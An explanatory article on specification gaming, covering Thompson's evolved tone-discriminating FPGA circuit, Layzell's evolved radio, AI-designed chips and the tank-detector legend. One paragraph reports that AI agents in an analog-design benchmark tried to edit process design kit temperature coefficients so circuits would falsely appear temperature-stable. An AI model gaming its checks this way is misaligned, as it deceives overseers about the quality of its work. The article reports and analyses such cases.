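### From a flat line to a clean answer

Each test took five seconds, so a generation took about four minutes and the whole experiment two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project while it ran, and an oscilloscope on the output pin let him see what the best circuits were doing.

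The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant +5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input, but the high parts of the wave carried a ripple too fast for the chip's gates to follow as logic. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. This improved until about generation 1,100, when a different approach took over. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz. The waveforms grew odder, and Thompson writes that by generation 2,550 they "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

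By generation 2,800 the output had reversed, and was now low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This did not lower the score, which uses the absolute value of the difference. The only remaining fault was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on the oscilloscope, apart from occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the algorithm run to generation 5,000 without seeing any further change. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, with no perceptible delay, whenever the tone changed.

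The 50 strings had become very similar before the scores began to rise. By the standards of many textbooks, the search would have been finished at that point. Gordon and Bentley attribute the later progress to neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged but can put the population one mutation away from an improvement.

### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, and removed the cells and wires that lay on none of them. About half remained. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if the score didn't fall. Some cells in the top left corner each had too little influence for the program to detect, but fixing them all together noticeably worsened the circuit's performance. He tested those cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare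 spikes.

Thompson could not hold the last 32 cells at constant values without making the circuit worse. Several had no connected path to the output. Fixing the values of the unconnected cells in the top left corner had a small effect, either stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Fixing the value of one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although nothing used its computed output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

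During evolution the chip's case had been at 31°C, give or take 5°C. At that temperature the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz, so the 1 kHz and 10 kHz test tones were both well clear of the boundary. He then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. These changes shifted the boundary. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

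Thompson also suspected that the circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon. He loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. When he moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another worked perfectly.

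### What the retellings changed

A more dramatic version of the story became popular. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says the circuit used 37 logic gates, five of them unconnected to the rest, and that disabling any one of those five destroyed its ability to distinguish the tones. The figure of 37 probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output but stopped the circuit working if disconnected. Thompson's paper gives a total of 32. He counted the cells he could not hold fixed without harming the circuit, so the total should already include the unconnected ones, and he reports a severe effect for only one of those.

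*On the Origin of Circuits* also says that the final program "did not work reliably" on other FPGAs of the same type. The 1996 paper contains no such test. Thompson asked whether the circuit would fail on another chip, but investigated this using a different region of the same chip. The claim did have some support by 2007. Gordon and Bentley say that the design was not portable to a different FPGA, and when Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later loaded it onto a nominally identical chip, its performance got worse. Some versions of the story say that it failed completely, which is more than Thompson and Layzell found.

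Both popular articles add that, after further evolution, the circuit could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. Davidson opens by describing Thompson's demonstration of this. It was a separate experiment, and the 1996 paper gives no data on it.

### How it kept time

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works". Part of the trouble was that test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA, as Layzell points out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). Thompson and Layzell spent months analyzing the circuit. They brought internal signals out to the chip's pins one at a time, although this sometimes stopped the circuit from working.

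The circuit responds to the length of a single high pulse. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all its feedback loops stop and every gate settles at a fixed value. Nothing else seems to happen until the input falls, 50 or 500 microseconds later. The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of that fall, so the circuit somehow retains information about how long the pulse lasted, even though it seems inactive for nearly all of it.

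Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. A detector they built for very brief signals found none circulating in the loops. When they simulated the circuit with many different delays, it never worked, and neither did a copy they built from separate chips.

The researchers could explain what happens after the pulse. Some of the loops begin to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length, and the rest of the circuit turns that difference into a steady output. An early ancestor in the same evolutionary run oscillated at one frequency after a long pulse and another after a short pulse, but did not turn the difference into a steady output. Their best guess about the timing was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could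 not confirm it.

The unconnected cells probably fine-tune the timing of signals. They all lie on or next to the path of signals whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

A circuit with feedback can behave well for hours and then suddenly change, which a five-second test would not reveal. The analysis showed that this circuit returns to the same fixed logic state during every high half of the wave, so Thompson and Layzell thought such a change very unlikely.

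### Putting the missing requirement in the test

In 1996, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. The chips could run in parallel, so this needn't slow evolution down.

Thompson ran a smaller version with five chips, in work associated with *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). As Gordon and Bentley describe it, he listed the conditions that affected the tone circuit, including temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, and position on the chip. He then let the final population from the first experiment continue to evolve on five FPGAs kept at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Circuits tested at the extremes often worked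 everywhere in between, though this was not guaranteed.

In a further experiment, Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolving circuits could use but did not have to. Their paper *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000) belongs to this line of work. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly. Nobody had required it to obey the rules of digital logic, but the test covered a range of chips and conditions, so a circuit that happened to work as digital logic did well, for the same reason that human designers prefer such circuits. The circuit's signals were full of brief transients, though, and Thompson suspected that human designers would not have found the design.

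### Newer chips

Experiments of this kind became rare after Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) that Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did on those chips, but manufacturers later kept this information secret and encrypted the configuration files. Research resumed after others worked out the file format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

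Whitley and colleagues first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four iCE40 chips of the same model. It ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so chips of the same model differ measurably. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. On two it produced nothing, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. On its original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and after refrigeration it gave no signal until the chip had warmed up. It recovered each time. This is much better evidence of failure on other chips than anything in Thompson's 1996 paper, but the circuit was an oscillator rather than a tone discriminator, and its frequency was unstable to begin with.

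An earlier project, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), had also found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on temperature and on the individual piece of silicon.

The tone experiment has also been repeated on modern hardware. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40 chip in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022). Their set-up can reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches.

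### Whether the tone circuit is specification gaming

Thompson wanted a circuit of 100 cells, without a clock, that would output 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other, and evolution produced one. He also wanted to find out what evolution would do if it could freely use the physical behaviour of the silicon, so the use of stray effects was part of what he hoped to see. Given those aims, the circuit was a welcome surprise, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

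An engineer who wanted to sell a thousand tone detectors would need the circuit to work on every chip, in summer and winter. Most engineers would take this so much for granted that they might not write it down. The same circuit, with the same perfect score on one chip in one laboratory, would then count as specification gaming by the 2020 definition, because it would not meet the unwritten requirement to work on other chips and at other temperatures. Thompson called over-dependence on the conditions of evolution the "outstanding problem" with his approach, but wrote that nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

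Even for the engineer, this is a mild form of gaming, because Thompson's circuit did tell the tones apart, whereas flipping the Lego block did not accomplish the task. The circuit is more like the cleaning robot that may fail in the morning because all its "dirty" photographs were taken in the evening.

Some experiments with evolved circuits produced clearer exploits. Before Thompson calibrated the score, circuits that copied their input earned points without telling the tones apart. The oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* met their target by aliasing, in which a fast oscillation is sampled too rarely and so appears to be a slow one. For example, a 9 kHz wave measured 10,000 times a second can give the same readings as a 1 kHz wave. If the designers wanted a true 1 kHz signal, such a circuit would be gaming the measurement even on its original chip.

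The tone circuit's perfect score was not suspicious, unlike the scores of Krcah's jumpers and Feldt's landings, because a properly designed circuit would have earned it too. Thompson discovered the circuit's limits only because he moved it to another part of the chip and varied its temperature with a light bulb and an open window.

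## The evolved radio and other circuits that depended on their surroundings

Thompson's tone circuit depended on the room's temperature and the chip it had evolved on. His colleague Paul Layzell evolved circuits from separate transistors, and some of these depended on other equipment in the laboratory. The best known is the evolved radio, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily and seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

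### The evolvable motherboard

Thompson's chip was hard to analyse because probes could not reach its inner parts. Layzell built a larger and more accessible test bed, the evolvable motherboard. It is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches, with plug-in boards that carry the components. A string of bits determines which switches are closed, and so how the components connect. A computer can set the whole grid in less than a millisecond. The grid allows roughly 10⁴²⁰ circuits, most of them useless because they join every wire to every other.

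A closed switch on this board acts like a resistor of 50 ohms or more, with a little capacitance and inductance, and evolution made use of this from the start. In an early experiment, Layzell seeded the population with a poor design for a NOT gate, a circuit that gives a high output for a low input and the reverse. After about 470 generations the best score had tripled, although the circuit was still the same single transistor wired to the same points. The circuit worked better when one of its connections had a low resistance, and the evolved version lowered that resistance by using all the spare paths on the board in parallel.

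For the oscillator, Layzell plugged in ten transistors and no capacitors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies usually need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted a precise frequency of 25 kHz (one cycle every 40 microseconds) without capacitors.

### Why noise earned points

A loop of logic gates will usually oscillate with little help, but transistors oscillate only if the voltages across them are in the right range, which hardly ever happens in a randomly wired circuit. Layzell first tried rewarding only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but this failed because the early circuits did not oscillate, so the search had no oscillation to improve. He therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise. This made sense because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier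 that feeds its output back to its own input.

The fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

The computer sampled the output 20 times at intervals of 100 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds in all. The first term, a, is the average amplitude, and f is the average frequency. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target and falls by one for every hertz of error in either direction. f_min / f_max is the lowest of the 20 frequency readings divided by the highest, so it equals 1 only if the frequency is constant.

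The constant k comes from the instrument that measured the frequency by converting it to a voltage. The instrument gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, so k is about 0.12 millivolts per hertz. The frequency term is therefore 3 volts for a steady 25 kHz wave, 2.4 volts for a steady 20 kHz wave, and 2 volts for a wave that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz.

Layzell had already blocked two exploits. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz, and any loose wire picks up some of it as hum. The 60 Hz threshold kept circuits from getting credit for hum as an oscillation. The formula would have given hum only about 6 millivolts, but a small advantage can matter when every other circuit scores almost nothing. The frequency-to-voltage converter also prevented aliasing, which some of the evolved oscillators in the previous section had exploited.

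The threshold did nothing about higher frequencies, however, and the reward for amplitude favoured circuits that amplified whatever reached them.

### What the circuits picked up

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

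Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from the PCs in the laboratory, and that the signals happened to be stable enough during the 2-millisecond test, which is 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

The signals were also barely strong enough for the converter, which needed more than 10 millivolts to register them. If both terms of the score were in volts, an amplitude of 50 millivolts added only 0.05, while the frequency could add up to 3. So the amplitude reward probably steered the search towards amplifiers in the early generations, and most of the score then came from the brief steadiness of the radio signal.

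A radio needs an aerial, and these circuits used the copper tracks printed on the motherboard. The tracks led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The high impedance matters because a radio wave induces only a tiny voltage in a short piece of copper, and an input that drew much current would drain it. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were similarly sensitive. Their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, and it stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed.

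*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a later article by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, contains the phrase "we achieved this" about the aerial, as though the researchers had installed it. This is probably careless wording, since the same passage then describes the evolutionary process as using the switches and circuit boards.

The signal was weak and erratic, and looked steady only because the test was so short, although people sometimes say the circuit picked up a clean signal at the target frequency and reproduced it. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, but they don't describe any test in which they switched the computers off, or say how many circuits behaved this way. Their explanation is plausible, particularly given the effect of the hand, but the evidence for it is much weaker than what Thompson and Layzell gathered in months of work on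 the tone circuit.

### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

Layzell had found a stranger dependence in 1998, when he evolved a NOT gate from scratch rather than from his own design. For about 2,000 generations, no circuit reliably did better than a constant output. Then one did, and 50 generations later the score was around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000.

Current needs a complete path from the positive supply to 0 volts, but the winning circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line. The path instead ran through the 10-million-ohm oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output. The circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, but replacing the transistors made almost no difference to its score.

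The oscilloscope Layzell used to check the circuit had become one of its components, so looking at the screen could not reveal the problem. He found it by tracing the wiring. A later simulation confirmed the explanation, because the circuit worked when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope. Layzell also evolved a NOT gate that didn't rely on the oscilloscope, though it used eight transistors for a job his own crude design had attempted with one.

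Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage.

The circuit did not need the iron to oscillate. When the researchers loaded the circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. Unplugging the iron had disturbed the circuit enough to stop its oscillation. The circuit did depend on the order in which the computer set its switches. When the computer set the same switches in a different order, the circuit did not oscillate, perhaps because only the original order left an electric charge in the right place.

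Layzell had not meant to specify the order of the switches. But the computer always set them in the same order, so evolved circuits could depend on it just as they depended on the transistors.

### A new sense or a failed oscillator

Bird and Layzell present the radio as a success. They wanted to know how animals acquire new senses, and they argue that evolution tinkers with whatever is available. Their example is a bone that was part of the gill apparatus in early fish, later supported the jaw, and eventually carried sound in the ears of land animals. In the same way, tracks that Layzell had laid to connect switches became an aerial, although nobody had given the circuit a sensor.

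They could find only one earlier device of this sort. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Threads of iron grew where current flowed and dissolved where it didn't, and Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current. He trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day. He also grew threads that responded to magnetism or acidity.

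Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. A programmer must specify how each outside influence affects each component, and includes only the influences that seem relevant. Nobody simulating an oscillator would have included the PC on the next desk. Evolution in the simulator could combine the included influences in new ways but could not add others.

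Sims's swimmers exploited an effect that he had not intended to put in his simulated water, but they are not a counterexample, because the effect was an arithmetical error that a real swimmer could not have used. The oscilloscope fits the argument better. A simulation reproduced its role well, but only after Layzell had discovered that the oscilloscope played a part in the circuit.

The radio failed as a 25 kHz oscillator even in the laboratory where it evolved. It generated no steady wave, and its score depended on other people's computers. That makes it a clearer case of specification gaming than Thompson's circuit, which did tell the tones apart on its own chip.

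A longer test would probably have exposed the fluctuating frequency, and a metal enclosure would have blocked most of the radio waves. Bird and Layzell don't report trying either, and they had little need to, since they already had ten working oscillators. They acknowledge that circuits like these don't always work elsewhere, and compare them to animals that specialise in an unchanging habitat. They think constraints that made the circuits easier to understand would also remove the advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors.

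The two readings are compatible because they are based on different purposes for the experiment. The radio suited Bird and Layzell's later question about sensors much better than Layzell's original question about oscillators.

### Modern chips that engineers cannot explain

Computers still design circuits that puzzle engineers. In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published a method for designing wireless chips in *Nature Communications*. The method shapes the metal structures that guide radio waves on the chip, such as antennas and signal splitters. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said, as quoted in The Engineer. He also warned of pitfalls that human designers still have to correct.

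Two conference papers followed in 2025. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* covers power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz, and *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* extends the automation from a chip's specification to a layout ready for manufacture. In 2026 Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The article also reports that the prototypes outperformed the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

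The comparison is apt because many of these methods divide the layout into small squares and decide whether each one contains metal. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) uses a grid of 15 × 15 squares, which allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. Exact simulation of the electric and magnetic fields is too slow to test more than a tiny fraction of them. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on about 75,000 example circuits to predict how a pattern will behave, and used a genetic algorithm to search for patterns with good predicted performance. The Princeton method also relies on deep learning to save time, as James (2025) reports in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*.

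A search of this kind can exploit the network's mistakes, just as Sims's creatures exploited the errors in their simulator. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "optimization illusion". The search finds a design whose behaviour is close to the target according to the network, but far from it according to the exact simulation that the network imitates. This can happen even if the network was accurate on the examples held back to test it, because the search moves into regions with few training examples. The most ambitious targets tend to lie in such regions.

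Designers can catch this before manufacture by running the exact simulation on the final design. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reports this check for four antennas. Three came within 0.2 GHz of the predicted frequency and 1.5 decibels of the predicted signal depth, and the fourth missed at least one of these limits.

A group at the University of Southern California avoids the problem by not using a network to predict performance. According to *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), Vinay Chenna's algorithm changes one piece of metal at a time, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improves. It allows only layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips. Chenna says he and his colleagues cannot yet explain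 why the resulting shapes perform so well.

The group's newer method uses a neural network only to represent shapes. In *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization*, Zolkov, Chenna and Hashemi (2026) require that every signal path connect its terminals, that separate paths keep a minimum distance, and that no piece of metal float unattached. A full simulation then supplies every performance figure, so the search has no predictive network whose errors it could exploit. It could still exploit an error in the simulator, and the best protection against that is to measure a real chip. The group built three couplers, which split a signal into two equal parts a quarter of a cycle apart. The measured parts differed by less than 1 decibel in strength and were within 2 degrees of the intended timing.

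Nobody can say in simple terms why a certain scatter of metal on these chips makes a good amplifier, but a simulation based on known physics predicts that it will. Layzell's oscillators, by contrast, failed in simulation, which meant that they relied on something he had not identified. Even when a simulation predicts that a design will work, an engineer who can't explain the design will find it harder to guess which untested conditions might break it.

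There seems to be no published case of a manufactured chip from this research that turned out to be an exploit like the evolved radio. But one could easily go unreported, since research groups have little reason to write about chips that failed.

Exploits have occurred in simulated circuit design, though. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents spend hours designing analogue circuits. A review found that agents had tried to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the files that describe how a manufacturer's components behave. Setting those coefficients to zero could make a circuit look unaffected by temperature without changing the circuit. The researchers now grade the circuits in a separate environment, where the agents cannot access the files.

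## The story of the tank detector that learned the weather

Teachers of machine learning often warn their students with a story in which the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train the network on half of each set and test it on the other half, and it gets every test photograph right. They give it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

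This is how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story in 2008, adding that he had never found an original source. The network resembles Thompson's tone circuit, which also got a perfect score and then did worse in conditions the test had left out. But Thompson published his measurements, while nobody has found a paper, a report or a witness for the tank network's failure, although Gwern Branwen and several others searched for more than five years. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collects the known versions and concludes that the events probably never happened.

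### The versions

The earliest printed version in Branwen's collection appeared in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from around 1960 that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. They called it a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story that year in nearly the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but he dropped the phrase "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The 1972 edition of the book does not contain the story.

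In both of Dreyfus's versions, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy day, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. Fraser (1998) gives the same weather and the same 200 photographs as Yudkowsky, and says the story "might be apocryphal".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version of the tank story in 2011 that didn't involve the weather. Somebody had developed two rolls of film differently, so the pictures of one kind were slightly darker, and a perceptron measured the total light. He also told a story about a friend in Italy whose perceptron could tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to distinguish them, and his friend checked and agreed. Minsky took part in the events of the Bach story himself, but he named no people, date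 or institution for the tank story.

Branwen's collection also includes a 2002 lecture at Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (2006), a statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg (2007) and an introduction to AI by Blay Whitby (2012). They disagree about almost everything:

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
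| Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks on a sunny day) | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Fraser (1998) | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks on a cloudy day) | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| Rice lecture (2002) | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glamorous publicity shots versus fuzzy spy photographs | Unmanned tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
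| Hayles (2006) | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | The network failed on pictures of both in one landscape |
| Rugg (2007) | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona versus the grey winter steppes | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Forest with and without tanks | Weather (tanks on cloudy days) | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Minsky (2011) | Forest with and without tanks | Darker film | The researchers noticed within hours |
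| Whitby (2012) | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning) | The network answered "tank" when the tank was completely out of sight |

The date also varies, from the time of the early perceptrons to the 1980s to the Gulf War of 1991. One man remembers hearing a version in 1984 that had pigeons instead of a neural network.

People garble true stories too, so the contradictions don't prove that nothing happened. The lack of an original source is better evidence against the story, since citations usually lead back to Dreyfus and stop there. Kaufman adds that the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and that nobody from such a project has come forward to correct the details. He also found it suspicious that the earliest tellers already called a recent event a legend, but he withdrew part of this argument in 2017 after learning that researchers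 had been working on tank recognition since the early 1960s.

### Fredkin's question

The best lead is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in February 2013, saying that the story came from him. He wrote that about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard somebody present a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

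If Fredkin remembered correctly, a tank-detecting network existed in the 1960s and somebody publicly suggested that brightness explained its success. In his account, as in Dreyfus's, the photos with tanks were the sunny ones. But he was writing from memory fifty years later and could have heard many retellings by then, and no second witness has confirmed the exchange.

Even if Fredkin's memory was accurate, it would not establish that the network used brightness. He did not mention any test of his suggestion or any new photographs on which the network failed, and he did not name the speaker or the year. Branwen argues that Fredkin knew most people in a small field, so he would have heard about a confirmation and mentioned it. That is reasonable, but it relies on Fredkin's silence as evidence that there was no confirmation.

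### Kanal and Randall's tank detector

Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work that Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall of the electronics company Philco-Ford published in *Recognition system design by statistical analysis* (1964). They wanted to find tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer of their network made a yes-or-no decision about one small patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlapped. Two further levels of units combined these decisions. Kanal and Randall calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of adjusting them step by step in training.

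Before the network saw a photograph, they reduced it to black and white points, using an operation called the Laplacian. In its usual digital form, the Laplacian compares the brightness I of each point with that of its four neighbours:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

Suppose a point and three of its neighbours have brightness 10 and the fourth neighbour has brightness 20. Then L is 50 − 40 = 10. If the whole photograph is brighter by 100, L is 450 − 440, which is still 10. Any constant added to the whole picture cancels out. L is zero wherever the brightness is uniform and differs from zero at edges, such as the outline of a tank. A 1962 report by the Philco group, which Branwen quotes, notes that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

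The Laplacian matters because turning a photograph into black and white points does not by itself remove brightness. With a fixed threshold, a bright photograph would come out mostly white.

So a network that received only the processed images could not have measured the total light the way Minsky's perceptron did. But the Laplacian doesn't remove every trace of the weather. Shadows survive it because they have edges, and stronger light can increase the contrast, which makes L larger and pushes more points over a fixed threshold. Branwen, who found the paper's account of the processing hard to follow, adds that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting and from too low an altitude to show clouds.

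Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough that the Army agency behind the project classified the final reports, which prevented him and his colleagues from publishing the results. The money they had been promised then went to a group working on optical methods. The classified reports could describe a failure, but Kanal remembered the project as a success.

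It isn't certain that Fredkin heard Kanal or Randall speak. They did present a paper on detecting targets in aerial photographs on 26 August 1964 at WESCON, an electronics convention, and IEEE's *GRID-Bulletin* (1964) places that year's convention in Los Angeles. The place and approximate date fit. The phrase "random net" fits less well, because it suggests a perceptron with randomly chosen connections, but Kanal and Randall arranged theirs in a regular pattern.

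Other groups were also working on tanks. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, describes a trainable machine that had to tell tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. On images it had not seen in training, it correctly identified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, for a weighted average of 84.3%. If the average is weighted by number of samples, about five in six samples were tanks, and a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The report contains no story about the weather, but it weakens Branwen's argument that tanks were not a major subject of early neural network research, which makes it more plausible that the speaker in Los Angeles was someone else.

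### How a question could become an anecdote

Branwen proposes seven steps from Fredkin's question to the modern story. Some have documents behind them and others are guesses:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Kanal and Randall present their detector, and Fredkin attends | Their work is on record. Fredkin recalled a talk of this kind, but that it was theirs is conjecture |
| 2. Fredkin asks whether the network only detects brightness | Fredkin's recollection |
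| 3. Nobody can answer on the spot | Conjecture |
| 4. Listeners repeat the question until it becomes a statement of fact | Conjecture |
| 5. The researchers publish no rebuttal, so the story spreads | Kanal confirmed that the Army classified the results. The effect on the story is conjecture |
| 6. Tellers invent the missing details, such as how the failure came to light | The contradictory versions survive, but nearly all date from the 1990s or later |
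| 7. Dreyfus publishes a version that others copy | The publications and later quotations exist. How the story reached Dreyfus is unknown |

At step 3, Branwen also wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted Kanal and Randall to use black and white images. The Philco group was already interested in correcting for brightness in 1962, so Fredkin would have had to ask very early. If he asked at WESCON in 1964, it was too late to have influenced their choice.

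The weakest part is the gap of nearly thirty years between Fredkin's question and Dreyfus's article. Branwen found traces of the story only in the last decade of that gap, and most are memories written down much later. Besides the man who remembers the pigeons, a Reddit user recalled a version from the 1980s, and a reader heard the story from a lecturer in 1990. A BBC documentary broadcast in November 1991 contains a similar story, which Branwen attributes to Dreyfus. If the memories are right, the story was already circulating before Dreyfus published it. There is also some slight evidence that he was not the only source afterwards. Branwen finds that the number of images in the 1964 paper matches the story, but Dreyfus gave no numbers. The match could be a coincidence, since researchers like round numbers. Otherwise, somebody who knew the paper must have passed the figures on separately.

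### Why the held-out photographs did not help

The researchers in the story sensibly keep half their photographs out of training to check whether the network has merely memorised the rest. A network with enough adjustable weights could learn which training photographs contain tanks without learning anything that applies to new ones. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does much worse on new examples from the same source.

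In a biased dataset, by contrast, the way people collected the examples links the label to an irrelevant cue throughout the data. Here the cue is the weather. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but fails where the classifier is meant to work.

The difference shows up in the scores of three idealised networks. Suppose that half of the photographs in every set contain tanks, and that in the new photographs the weather has nothing to do with the tanks:

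| What the network has learned | Training photographs | Held-out photographs from the same days | New photographs from other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise each training photograph | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| To recognise the weather | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| To recognise tanks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The held-out test rules out the first network. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have to guess on new ones, and the chance of guessing all 100 correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. But the test cannot distinguish the second network from the third. Every photograph of a tank in the collection shows a cloudy day and every photograph without one shows a sunny day, so the same is true of any half of the collection. Shuffling and splitting the photographs again would not have helped, nor would taking ten thousand more on the same days.

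The Pentagon's photographs reveal the fault because they were taken on other days. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it is later used on. The researchers could have found the fault themselves by taking more photographs on another day, and could have prevented it by photographing the woods with and without tanks in both kinds of weather.

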